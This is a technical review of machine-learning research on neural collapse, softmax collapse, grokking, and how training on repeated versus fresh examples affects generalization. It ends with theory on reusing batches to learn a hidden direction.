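Papyan and colleagues compared each network's test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error to its accuracy at the last epoch. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and network, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. The largest gain was 3 points, for a DenseNet on STL10. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the DenseNet on CIFAR100, 1 point for the ResNet on ImageNet, and 2.7 points for the DenseNet on ImageNet.

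Robustness here means the size of the smallest change to an image that changes the network's classification, relative to the size of the image. Most of the improvement in robustness came during the terminal phase. The median gain was 0.025 and the mean was 0.245, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the rest.

It isn't clear that collapse caused these gains. The researchers tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination and kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch, which biases the comparison in favor of the last epoch. They also divided the learning rate by 10 twice during training. When this happened after the network had reached zero training error, the smaller steps alone may have improved accuracy.

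These networks reached zero error by training on the same images repeatedly, but collapse may not strictly require repetition. If every image had one unmistakable label, a network could in principle get close to zero error on an endless supply of new images, and its features might then collapse in the same way. Papyan and colleagues did not test this.

### Softmax collapse

In the three-class example, the network can keep lowering its loss by making a larger. The probability that it gives to the right class is

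p = 1/(1 + 2e^(−1.5a))

which rises with a, although no answer ever changes. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this naïve loss minimization. The parameters θ move by a step d that multiplies every score by the same number c > 1:

f(θ + d, x) = c · f(θ, x) for every input x

Enlarging the weights often has this effect. In many networks with L layers and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by 2 to the power L. Once the networks in these experiments had fitted their training sets, their updates became strongly aligned with the direction that enlarges the weights. In the output layers, the cosine between the updates and that direction reached 0.9.

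The growth eventually runs into the limits of computer arithmetic. Softmax, the function that turns scores z into probabilities, is

p_y = e^(z_y) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

where y is the right answer and the sum runs over all answers. In the usual 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³, or about one ten-millionth, to 1 gives exactly 1. So when the right answer's score leads all the others by more than about 16, the sum rounds to its largest term. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and training stops adjusting the right answer's score. This is softmax collapse. In the three-class example, it happens when a is around 11.

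Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and tracked the share of training examples in this state. Test accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse set in. Collapse came later with 64-bit numbers and earlier with 16-bit numbers or smaller training sets. When they trained on 40 percent of the pairs, it came before test accuracy had improved at all. Deliberately setting the right answer's gradient to zero stopped generalization in much the same way, which is good evidence that the missing gradient is the cause.

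They tested two remedies. One replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that changes much more slowly, x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this change, networks grokked without weight decay on modular addition, on a second artificial task and on a small set of MNIST images, even though their weights grew substantially. The other remedy removes the part of each gradient that lies along the current weights:

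∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ · ∇L / θ · θ) θ

Networks trained this way generalized without first overfitting, and one reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 updates.

These results suggest why some grokking experiments fail without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the weights along the direction in which they would otherwise grow. This keeps the scores out of the range where rounding matters and prevents updates from merely making the network more confident. With squared error, which penalizes outputs for overshooting their targets, larger scores often don't lower the loss. This fits the cases in which shallow networks trained with squared error grokked without weight decay.

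The delay also depends on how easily a network can memorize its inputs. Prieto and colleagues represented each number with a random code of 14 binary digits instead of the usual separate symbol. The network still trained for many epochs on a fixed set of additions, but training and test accuracy now rose together.

Rounding may also cause late gains. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced sudden loss spikes in long runs with the Adam optimizer to the same rounding error. In modular division, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy.

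Softmax collapse should be uncommon on fresh text. If a phrase is followed by a comma three times in four and by one other token otherwise, the best prediction gives the comma a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. A lead of 16 means odds of about nine million to one, which is right only where the context practically determines the next token. Some text does contain such places, and Liu, Cao and colleagues argue that rounding on only some of the examples can make weights grow quickly without causing visible spikes.

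### Losing generalization after very long training

Varma and colleagues made networks lose a learned rule by removing training examples. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, report a similar loss with the training set unchanged. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images without weight decay, starting from weights eight times their usual size. They allowed ten million updates with batches of 200 images, or two million epochs.

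Test accuracy began to rise rapidly after about 100,000 updates and peaked at around a million. By ten million it had fallen to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Softmax collapse cannot be the cause, because the network was trained with squared error and 64-bit numbers. With weight decay set to 0.01, test accuracy instead slipped slightly after its peak and then stayed high for most of the remaining run.

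In a follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) found a late decline in a small transformer trained on modular addition. Its test accuracy averaged 97 percent while it generalized well and 68 percent afterwards. Prakash and Martin exaggerate in describing the declines in both tasks as a return to chance. Guessing would give 10 percent on digits and less than 1 percent on addition modulo 113, so the networks kept much of what they had learned.

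Prakash and Martin link the decline to what they call correlation traps. They look for these traps by shuffling the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern but keeps the individual values. If the shuffled matrix still has unusually large eigenvalues, a likely reason is that a few weights have become extremely large. Traps became numerous as accuracy fell, and patterns in the first layer of the MNIST network came to look like particular digits, a sign of memorization.

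But traps also appeared in the run with weight decay, where accuracy barely fell, and the researchers did not remove the traps to see whether accuracy recovered, so the cause is still unknown. They also found unusual weight statistics in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open language models from OpenAI, but did not measure a decline in generalization there. The evidence for the decline comes from small networks that saw the same few examples two million times, far more repetition than occurs in pretraining.

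### The conditions that language models break

A language model is also a classifier. Each token in its vocabulary is a class, the feature vector is the last hidden state computed from the preceding text, and the correct label is the next token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which one normally expects neural collapse and explain why language models meet none of them. They studied models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

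| Condition | Image classifiers | Models trained on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| At most one more class than there are feature dimensions | 10 to 1,000 classes | 29,233 tokens, but only 64 to 1,024 dimensions |
| Equally common classes | The same number of images in each class | About 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000 |
| One right label for each input | Nearly always | Often several possible next tokens |
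| Training past zero error | 300 or 350 epochs | 1, 3 or 10 epochs, ending far from zero error |

The first condition is geometric, because spacing classes equally takes one dimension fewer than the number of classes. Three classes need a plane, four need three-dimensional space, and 29,233 would need 29,232 dimensions.

The third condition rules out full collapse even for a perfect model. More than half of the texts in TinyStories open with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The model computes its features from the preceding words alone, so it has a single feature vector for this opening. That vector belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of the other tokens that can follow, so the features of these classes cannot collapse to a separate point for each class.

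### Partial movement toward collapse

Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters and tested whether they moved toward collapse. With larger models and longer training, each token's features were less spread out relative to the distances between tokens. The token means also became more evenly distributed over a sphere, a looser arrangement that remains possible when there are more classes than dimensions. The models' predictions agreed more often with the nearest token mean. The weight vectors did not become more aligned with the token means; their alignment only became more uniform across tokens.

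Models closer to neural collapse also predicted held-out text better. The correlation persisted when Wu and Papyan changed only the random seed. They take this as a hint that collapse may contribute to generalization, though a favorable initialization could also improve both.

The design does not isolate repetition, because the models that trained for more epochs also had more updates.

One of the measures is also questionable. For two tokens c and c′ with spreads σ_c² and σ_c′², the usual ratio of spread to distance is

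(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

Wu and Papyan divided this ratio by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart. If every feature vector doubles in length, the usual ratio stays the same, but their version falls to a quarter of its value. A model with longer feature vectors therefore looks more collapsed even if its tokens overlap just as much. Abrahao reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) that a measure of this kind produced a false trend with model size, spanning two orders of magnitude, in an earlier version of that work. The problem does not affect the findings on evenness or on the nearest mean, which don't depend on vector length.

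### Where the variance lies

Abrahao measured shares of variance, which have no such problem with length. The study covers 14 finished models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It sorts the hidden states just before the last layer by the token that comes next, and groups the tokens into ten categories with similar average states. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

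total = within tokens + between tokens of one category + between categories

In 13 of the 14 models, 79 to 91 percent of the variance lay within tokens, meaning between different contexts that precede the same token. Differences between tokens of the same category made up 4 to 13 percent, and differences between categories made up 4 to 12 percent. The exception was GPT-2 XL, with 69 percent within tokens and 28 percent between categories. In a fully collapsed network, the share within tokens would be zero.

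The shares showed no consistent trend with model size. This conflicts with a simple reading of Wu and Papyan's results, that larger models come steadily closer to collapse. Their models differed from these in size, training text and length of training, so both results could hold for the models measured.

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, so Abrahao could follow the shares over time. The share between categories stayed at about 3 percent for the first 16 updates and rose abruptly between updates 32 and 64. It peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first 512 updates, then fell to about 6 percent between updates 4,000 and 32,000. In four of six model sizes it later rose again, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. It recovered only slightly in the largest model and mostly kept falling in the one-billion-parameter model.

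Abrahao then repeated the analysis on OLMo-2-1B, an open model from another developer, with four criteria set in advance. The results met three of them. The share between categories was 20 percent after about a billion tokens, 8 percent after 21 billion, 12 percent after 1.3 trillion, and 11 percent at the end of training, after 4 trillion.

This timing is nearly the reverse of that in image classifiers, where the pattern keeps tightening after the network has fitted its training set. In Pythia, the structure was clearest in the first half percent of training, long before the model could have fitted its corpus, and it weakened while the loss was still improving. So this structure does not need a terminal phase. It is also not neural collapse, because most of the variance remained within tokens even when the structure was clearest.

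### Why the average cosine is no evidence

Researchers have sometimes treated an average cosine near −1/(K − 1) between K class means as a sign of the symmetric arrangement. Abrahao also did, but withdrew the claim after showing that the value results from how the vectors are prepared.

Before comparing directions, one subtracts the overall mean from the class means, so the resulting vectors v₁ to v_K add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then also zero:

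0 = Σ_k ‖v_k‖² + Σ_(j≠k) ⟨v_j, v_k⟩

If all the vectors have the same length r, the first sum is Kr² and the second is K(K − 1)r² times the average cosine. The average cosine must therefore be −1/(K − 1), however the vectors are arranged.

Take four classes whose centered means are (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0). Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3. A perfect tetrahedron has the same average, but here the first two classes share one point and the last two share another. (With three classes the average is enough, because three vectors of equal length that add up to zero always form an equilateral triangle.)

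A valid test has to check each pair individually. Papyan and colleagues measured how much the cosines varied between pairs and how far each was from −1/(C − 1), so the objection does not apply to their results on image classifiers.

### A lower bound on the spread

Abrahao also proved that some spread is unavoidable when the choice between similar tokens depends on context. The proof covers a category with just two tokens, such as "a" and "an". Let q be the probability that the model gives to the first token, assuming that one of the two comes next, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. Then

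D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

where D is the spread of the features within the category, I is the amount of information that the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' weight vectors.

The proof starts from the fact that q must vary from one context to another if the context is informative. The model computes q by passing the difference between the two tokens' scores through an S-shaped curve with slope at most 1/4, so the variance of that difference must be at least 16 times the variance of q. Since the weight vectors are at most R apart, the score difference can vary that much only if the features are spread out. If the two tokens are equally common and the context almost determines which one appears, I is close to ln 2, or 0.69, and D must be at least about 2.8/R².

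An image classifier faces no such requirement, since it has nothing more to decide about a picture once it has the class.

The result is narrower than the title *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* suggests. It is a conjecture for categories with more than two tokens. The bound also gets lower as weight vectors get longer, so it rules out collapse only if something, such as weight decay, limits their length. In trained models, the inequality held for all 286 token pairs that Abrahao checked, but the score differences typically varied about 21 times as much as the bound requires.

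The bound also doesn't explain why most of the variance lies within single tokens. It concerns the total spread in a category, which showed no consistent relationship with I across categories. However, the spread between the average features of a category's tokens was larger where I was higher, meaning that the choice of token depended more on context. This held in all 16 combinations of model and grouping. It is good evidence that at least a small part of the spread is useful, rather than incomplete collapse that more training would finish.

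### Language models trained until they fit

None of these experiments trained a language model on repeated text until it fit that text, so they don't show what would happen to the geometry in that case. Wu and Papyan's ten-epoch models came closest but were still far from zero error.

Enough repetition could remove some of the obstacles. Long passages in a fixed corpus usually occur only once, so a large enough model could learn the one recorded continuation of each and become almost certain of it. The features of contexts followed by the same token might then cluster together, as the features of images in the same class do in image classifiers. But short openings such as "Once upon a time" would still have several continuations, and repetition would not change the relative frequencies of tokens or add dimensions to the feature space, so even a model that had memorized nearly all of its corpus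 could not reach the fully symmetric arrangement.

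## The same task trained on fresh and on repeated examples

To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers train two copies of one network on one task for the same number of updates. One copy reuses a fixed set of examples, and the other gets new examples at every update. This takes a practically endless supply of examples, so most researchers have used arithmetic problems or artificial images. (The design also works for fine-tuning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares language models that get 140 updates each, on either repeated or newly drawn solutions to the same problems.)

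The results seem to conflict. Repetition delayed generalization on small algorithmic tasks, made little difference to image classifiers, and let larger transformers learn arithmetic that they did not learn from fresh examples.

### Abrupt learning without a delay

Nanda and colleagues ran the comparison on three tasks, using transformers with one or two layers and the same strong weight decay as in their modular-addition runs:

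- adding two random five-digit numbers
- continuing a repeated passage, where a string of random symbols contains the same stretch twice and the network has to predict the second copy
- finding the largest number in a list in which exactly one number is 10 or higher

There are about 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so random sampling almost never repeats one. With fresh examples, training loss and held-out loss coincided on all three tasks. Both fell abruptly at some point, which researchers call a phase change. On the addition task, the loss fell in several steps, and separate curves for the six digits of the answer showed a sudden improvement for each digit.

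They then restricted the training set to 700 additions, or to 512 examples for each of the other tasks. The loss still dropped abruptly, but the training loss now fell long before the held-out loss. So in these networks, repeated examples were necessary for late generalization but not for abrupt learning.

The task with the repeated passage suggests why learning is abrupt. One part of the network has to record which symbol came before each position, and another has to use that record to find the earlier copy of the current symbol and read off what followed it. Because the symbols are random, neither part lowers the loss without the other. Each gets a useful training signal only once the other partly works, so progress is slow at first and then accelerates. Nanda and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation, but it fits their results because it would apply whether or not examples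 repeat.

They chose the small training sets by searching by hand for the size at which networks switch from memorizing to generalizing, because the delay appears there. At other sizes, repetition has other effects. For addition modulo 401, they trained on 30 percent of the 160,801 possible pairs with six different strengths of weight decay, and the network generalized immediately every time. It also generalized immediately with 20 percent of the pairs. With 5 or 10 percent, it memorized and never generalized. If any range of sizes produces a delay for this modulus, it probably lies between 10 and 20 percent.

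Training loss and test loss also fell together in a run on addition modulo 113 that used 95 percent of all pairs for training. But that network trained repeatedly on the same roughly 12,130 pairs, so the run is not another example of training on fresh data.

### Image classifiers before they fit their training set

Nakkiran and colleagues wanted to explain why networks that can memorize their training set still do well on new images. They proposed comparing each network to a twin that trains on fresh examples, and they split the test error accordingly:

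test error with reuse = test error with fresh examples + (test error with reuse − test error with fresh examples)

The bracketed term, called the bootstrap error, is the difference between two test errors, so it can be small even when the generalization gap is large.

CIFAR-10 has far too few images for a comparable single-pass run, so the experiment used six million artificial images in the same style, produced by a generative model and labeled by an accurate classifier. One copy of each network trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs, while the other made a single pass through five million. Both copies processed the same number of images in about 39,000 updates.

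At the end of training, the two copies had similar soft-error (one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label), even though one had seen a hundred times as many distinct images. This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The researchers also drew 500 convolutional architectures at random, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, and for these the two soft-errors were often within 3 percent of each other.

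A convolutional network has a fully connected counterpart that can represent every function the convolutional one can, and more. Both reached almost zero training error on the 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. It also learned faster from fresh images, where memorizing could not help either network. That difference in speed was enough to predict which network would generalize better from the small set, without relying on the usual explanation that training steers the convolutional network toward a better one of the many solutions that fit the data.

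Nakkiran and colleagues also varied the size of the reused set. Networks trained on fewer images fitted them sooner and then stopped improving. Until then, their test curves stayed fairly close to the curve for fresh images, though less so for the smallest sets.

### What the image comparison leaves out

Both copies stopped training when the one that reused images reached 1 percent training error. The comparison had to end there because that copy hardly changes afterwards, while the other continues to improve. The result therefore doesn't cover the terminal phase, where neural collapse and grokking occur. Nearly all of the modular-division run comes after that cutoff.

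The choice of soft-error also matters, because it can hide a real difference. Suppose that 70 percent of a certain kind of blurry image show cats and the rest show dogs. A network with endless fresh images learns these probabilities. If it always answers "cat", it is wrong 30 percent of the time. A network that has fitted every label in a small set tends to give confident answers in the same proportions as the labels, so it answers "cat" for about 70 percent of new images, more or less at random. It is wrong with probability

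0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Its soft-error is also 42 percent, since it is always confident. But the first network's soft-error is 42 percent too:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.42

The two networks have equal soft-error although one makes many more mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues chose soft-error partly for this reason, and they report that ordinary test error was usually close too, though less consistently. Test loss differed greatly. With repeated images, the weights keep growing and the network becomes extremely confident, so its mistakes add much more to the loss.

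The repeated images were also not exact copies, because in the main experiments the program randomly cropped and flipped each image every time it came up. Without this, the gap between the two models was larger. A second set of experiments, on photographs of dogs and birds, compared 120 epochs on 10,000 images with just under eight epochs on 155,000, so neither side of the comparison was a single pass.

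No theorem guarantees that training on fresh and on repeated examples gives similar results. The researchers constructed a linear-regression problem with 1,000 dimensions and 20 training examples in which fresh data gave far better results than repeated data. They observed the small gap in realistic image classification and could not yet explain it.

### Arithmetic that networks learned only with repetition

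On three mathematical problems, Charton and Kempe found that training on fresh examples could work much worse than training on repeated ones. Their transformers had 22 or 35 million parameters, far more than the models in the grokking experiments. In two of the problems, the inputs were pairs of whole numbers between 1 and a million. There are a trillion such pairs, so even a billion random examples contain hardly any repeats.

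One problem was to multiply the two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Every run used 600 million training examples, counting repeats:

| Distinct examples | Average exposures | Runs reaching at least 50% accuracy | Runs reaching 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 or 10 million | 600, 120 or 60 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
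| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 600 million | 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Accuracy on this problem rises in sudden steps, and the last two levels are about 51 and 99 percent. Most runs with 50 million distinct examples had therefore reached a full solution or were one step away from it. The models trained on fresh examples always output 0, which is correct about 3 percent of the time.

The researchers extended the budget to two billion examples for 19 runs with fresh data and 19 runs that repeated 100 million distinct examples. Five of the runs with repetition learned the task, and none of the fresh runs did. The fresh runs may only be slower, but if so, they would take more than three times as long as the best runs in the table.

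Another task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Most random pairs have a divisor of 1 or another small number, so plain accuracy would make a weak network look good. Charton and Kempe instead counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a network got right. After about a billion training examples, networks averaged 62 correct divisors when the examples were repeated from a set of 25 million, and 27 when the examples were fresh.

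Training on a small set of examples sped up early learning but limited the final result, so the best amount of repetition depended on the length of training. After 30 million examples, networks trained on only 1 or 5 million distinct ones predicted 20 divisors correctly, compared with 13 for all the others. The networks trained on 1 million then overfitted and stalled at 21, while those trained on 5 million stalled at about 38.

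The evidence is weaker for the last problem, finding the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space.) Four of 30 runs on repeated examples reached 99 percent accuracy, and none of the five runs on fresh examples did. Even if fresh runs had the same success rate, all five would fail about half the time. Earlier experiments give the claim some support, because four-layer networks had failed on matrices of this size even with large amounts of fresh data, while eight-layer networks had succeeded.

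### Repeating a small part of the data

A small training set speeds up learning but leads to overfitting, and a large one does the reverse. Charton and Kempe tried to get both advantages with what they call two-set training. They pick S examples at random from N and draw each training example from this small set with probability p, and otherwise from the rest. After T training examples, the average number of exposures is

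pT / S for the small set

(1 − p)T / (N − S) for the rest

For greatest common divisors, a quarter of the training examples came from a fixed set of 50,000 (p = 0.25, S = 50,000) and the rest from an unlimited supply. With T at 600 million, each example in the fixed set appeared about 3,000 times, and nearly all the others appeared once. The networks got 67 divisors right on average, compared with 25 when all the examples were fresh. So a network can benefit from repetition even when most of its training data is new.

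The method also worked for multiplication modulo 67. With 2.5 million repeated examples and an unlimited supply of fresh ones, 15 of 26 runs reached 99 percent accuracy. But when 1 million repeated examples made up a tenth of the training data, none of 26 runs learned the task.

Several follow-up experiments tested what makes the method work:

- Choosing the repeated examples deliberately hardly helped. Easy problems, rare answers and inputs known to help ordinary training did about as well as random examples or worse, apart from a slight gain with one mixture.
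- Replacing the repeated set with a new one after 25 to 100 exposures per example made no clear difference. The network evidently doesn't have to keep the same examples in memory for the whole run.
- Separating the two sets into different batches destroyed the benefit. The networks then got at most 15 divisors right, and none learned multiplication.

The last result is the strangest, because training with separate batches uses the same examples in the same proportions as training with mixed batches. In the run with 50,000 repeated examples, each one appeared only about once in 3,100 batches. Charton and Kempe ask how a network could treat such an example differently from a new one, but they have no answer.

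### Why this is not grokking

These experiments look like grokking because a network generalizes after many passes over a limited set. Charton and Kempe argue that they differ in several ways. There was no long delay between fitting the training set and generalizing. The training sets contained millions of examples, where grokking experiments use hundreds or thousands. The benefit for greatest common divisors also appeared with and without weight decay or dropout, whereas grokking is sensitive to the optimizer. (All of the optimizers they tried were versions of Adam, however.)

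The most informative evidence is a set of ten runs on the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, with 200,000 training examples. In every run, test loss stopped falling after the network had seen each example about ten times. In four runs, it later dropped again and accuracy rose above 95 percent before overfitting began. In the other six, overfitting began before any second drop, and accuracy stayed at about 2 percent. These networks learned the task only if they did so before overfitting, whereas in grokking a network generalizes after it overfits.

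That contrast may depend on when training stopped. The eigenvalue runs lasted up to 150 epochs, while the original modular-division network needed about 11,000 before it began to generalize. It is unknown whether the six failed networks would have succeeded with that much training.

Modular multiplication itself can produce grokking. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 study of multiplication modulo 113, used the same small transformer and settings as Nanda and colleagues. The numbers ran only from 1 to 112, and the network trained on 3,763 of the 12,544 possible pairs. It memorized these by about epoch 500 and generalized between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. The study differed from the experiments with modulo 67 in network size and input format as well as dataset size, so dataset size may not be the only cause of the different outcome.

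### Why repetition helped some networks and not others

Charton and Kempe found a large bootstrap error, to use the image study's term, but the network that reused examples did better, contrary to the usual worry. This doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who claimed a small gap only for realistic image classification, but it does mean that one cannot apply their result to other tasks without testing it.

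The shape of the learning curve is probably part of the explanation. Image classifiers improve steadily from early on, so a modest change in learning speed has only a modest effect on the final score. A network learning modular multiplication stays near chance for a long time and then improves in jumps. If repetition makes a jump happen just before the training budget runs out instead of just after, final accuracy can be 50 or 99 percent instead of 3. This doesn't explain why repetition makes the jump happen earlier.

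Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, reproduced the benefit of repeating examples on four tasks, including modular addition. Much of their analysis concerns sparse parity. In their main version, the input is a list of 20 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of six of them, which the network has to identify. The network needed about 1,500 updates when trained on a random set of 16,384 inputs, and more than 2,000 when trained on the full set of about a million possible inputs.

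Both networks went over their whole dataset at every update, so both saw each example equally often per update. The network trained on the small set still did better, so in this experiment the advantage came from having fewer distinct examples, not from seeing each one more often. Each of its updates also took much less computation, and its whole run took about a hundredth as much.

The explanation that Liu, Goel and colleagues propose is that small random sets contain accidental patterns that make one layer grow faster. Their simplest case is a label y that is the product of just two of d inputs, and a network that computes

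f(x) = (a/2)(w · x)² − 1

The weights w have to find the two relevant inputs. Their updates are proportional to a, which starts near zero, so they barely move at first. The updates to a are proportional to the average of

y (w · x)²

over the training set. For random initial weights, this average is on the order of 1/d over all possible inputs. On a random sample of N examples, accidental correlations raise it to about 1/√N, which is larger as long as N is below d². So a grows faster on a small sample, and w then learns faster because a is larger. The researchers prove a speedup for this case when training begins on a small sample and later switches to all the data.

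If this is right, the small set doesn't need to teach the network anything about the task. The researchers tested this by giving the small set random labels. Networks that trained on these before switching to a large set with correct labels learned about as fast as those that started on correct labels. A first phase with random labels also sped up learning on modular addition. This is strong evidence that much of the benefit comes from changing the sizes of the weights.

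It should then be possible to get the benefit without repetition. For parity, choosing suitable initial weights for each layer of a simple network completely closed the gap between small and large datasets. In a transformer, the weights that determine which inputs the network attends to were the ones that mattered. Runs on fresh data did best when these weights started at eight times their usual size, while runs with 100 epochs needed only twice the usual size. On some other tasks, such changes narrowed the gap without closing it. Repetition thus partly makes up for poor or untuned settings.

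That would help explain why the studies differ. The image networks were mostly standard designs that researchers had refined over years, and their task had no long plateau. Charton and Kempe used a single learning rate for all their main experiments, and no one seems to have checked whether better settings would let their networks learn multiplication from fresh examples. Liu, Goel and colleagues also found that small sets help more when the task is harder or the network is deeper, and less when the network is wider. They suspect that very wide networks benefit less because they learn fewer new features, as in lazy training.

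In their experiments, training on a small set alone and then moving to a larger one worked well, but two-set training failed when repeated and fresh examples were in separate batches. Their account doesn't explain that failure.

### A shorter plateau, at a price

Attention can create a similar bottleneck. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a network receives T random vectors of d numbers each, and the answer depends only on the last vector. The network must learn both to attend to that vector and to turn it into an answer. At the start it spreads its attention evenly, so the last vector gets only 1/T of the attention. This makes the learning signal weak, and in a simplified model the initial plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to T√d.

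The researchers then put one fixed vector in the relevant position with probability p and kept everything else random. The length of the plateau became roughly proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.25, the denominator is about 2.1, so the plateau is less than half as long. The network quickly learns the right answer for the repeated vector, which teaches it to attend to the last position. It then learns the other vectors faster. It also improved sooner on test data without the repeated vector. This resembles two-set training, except that only one vector repeats instead of a whole example.

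The advantage is temporary. After the plateau, the network learns the less common directions more slowly than it would without repetition, and more realistic transformers can overfit the repeated examples. In Charton and Kempe's experiments, the smallest training sets likewise gave the fastest start but later the lowest scores.

These experiments suggest that repeating examples can shorten the plateau before a network learns a rule at all, but can also add a delay between fitting the training set and generalizing. Whether repetition makes a network generalize earlier or later depends on which effect is larger, which in turn depends on the task, the number of distinct examples and the network's settings.

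Charton and Kempe believe that the many quotations and copied passages in web text already give language models this benefit during pretraining. Liu, Goel and colleagues doubt that researchers could observe an advantage from smaller datasets in pretraining, because web text already contains so many near-copies and because free-form text lacks the clear structure of their tasks. They expect a larger benefit in formal reasoning, where there is a definite rule to find.

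## What theory says a second pass changes

Some of Charton and Kempe's networks learned arithmetic only when their examples repeated. No one can derive that result for a whole transformer, but in simpler models theorists can calculate how many examples a learner needs with and without repetition. Most of the theory concerns two such models, linear regression and a neuron that has to find one direction hidden in random data. A second update on an old example can help the neuron more than an update on a new one, but in linear regression it helps at most as much.

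### One hidden direction

Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The label depends on a hidden direction θ, a vector of length 1:

y = g(⟨x, θ⟩)

The inner product ⟨x, θ⟩ measures how far x extends along θ, and g is a fixed function called the link. The learner is a neuron with a weight vector w, also of length 1. Its overlap with the hidden direction is m = ⟨w, θ⟩, which is 1 when w equals θ. A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.01 if d is 10,000. Weak recovery means raising the overlap to a level that does not shrink as d grows.

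Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that the difficulty for one-pass training depends on a single whole number, the information exponent. To find it, one writes g as a sum of Hermite polynomials:

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, …

The information exponent k is the lowest degree, from 1 upward, with a nonzero coefficient. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, and the average of Heₖ(⟨x, θ⟩) · Heₖ(⟨x, w⟩) is k! mᵏ. The average push toward θ at the start of training is therefore proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. Since m is then about 1/√d, each increase of 1 in k weakens that push by a factor of √d.

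With one example per update, the number of examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors:

- d if k = 1
- d log d if k = 2
- dᵏ⁻¹ if k is 3 or more

If the target is He₃, then k = 3, because He₃ has no correlation with z or with z² − 1. The plain cube z³ has k = 1, because the average of z · z³ is 3. Subtracting 3z to get He₃ removes this easily learned part. With step size γ, an average update raises the overlap m by about γm². The update also adds a random vector of length about γ√d, and scaling w back to length 1 then lowers the overlap by about γ²dm. For the gain to exceed the loss, γ must be below m/d, which is d^(−3/2) at the start. With γ near that limit, the overlap takes about 1/(γm) updates to double, which is d².

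With d = 1,000, this is on the order of a million examples, although on the order of a thousand contain enough information to identify θ. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this initial search uses nearly all of the examples when k is at least 2. After weak recovery, training the neuron takes only about d more examples.

### What the second update can use

Suppose the neuron has an activation function σ and trains on the loss −y σ(⟨w, x⟩), a simplification that theorists often use in place of squared error. With u = ⟨w, x⟩, an update on the example (x, y) is

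w → w + η y σ′(u) x

The label y appears only as a multiplier. At the start, u is almost independent of ⟨x, θ⟩, so the average movement along θ depends on the correlation between y and ⟨x, θ⟩. For He₃ this correlation is zero, so the first update makes almost no progress toward θ.

It does, however, change how the neuron responds to that same example:

1. The neuron's new response to x is u + η y σ′(u) ‖x‖². Because x has d entries, ‖x‖² is about d. With a step size of η = c/d, the response shifts by about c y σ′(u), which does not shrink as d grows. The response to x now depends on the label of x.
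2. The response to a different example x′ shifts by much less, because ⟨x, x′⟩ is only about √d. An update on a fresh example therefore cannot make use of the stored label.
3. A second update on x adds η y σ′(u + c y σ′(u)) x. The label now also appears inside σ′. Expanding this expression gives terms in y, y², y³ and so on, as if the neuron were also training on squared and cubed labels.
4. For He₃, the cubed label is correlated with the hidden direction. The average of z(z³ − 3z)³ is 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324, so the second update can move w along θ.

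Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, call the first step hidden progress. They prove that two updates on the same batch, with a batch size proportional to d, are enough for weak recovery whenever some polynomial of the label correlates with the hidden direction. In a simulation with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples, a neuron that reused its batch clearly overlapped with the He₃ direction after two steps. A neuron that received a new batch at each step learned nothing, although it was trained on more data.

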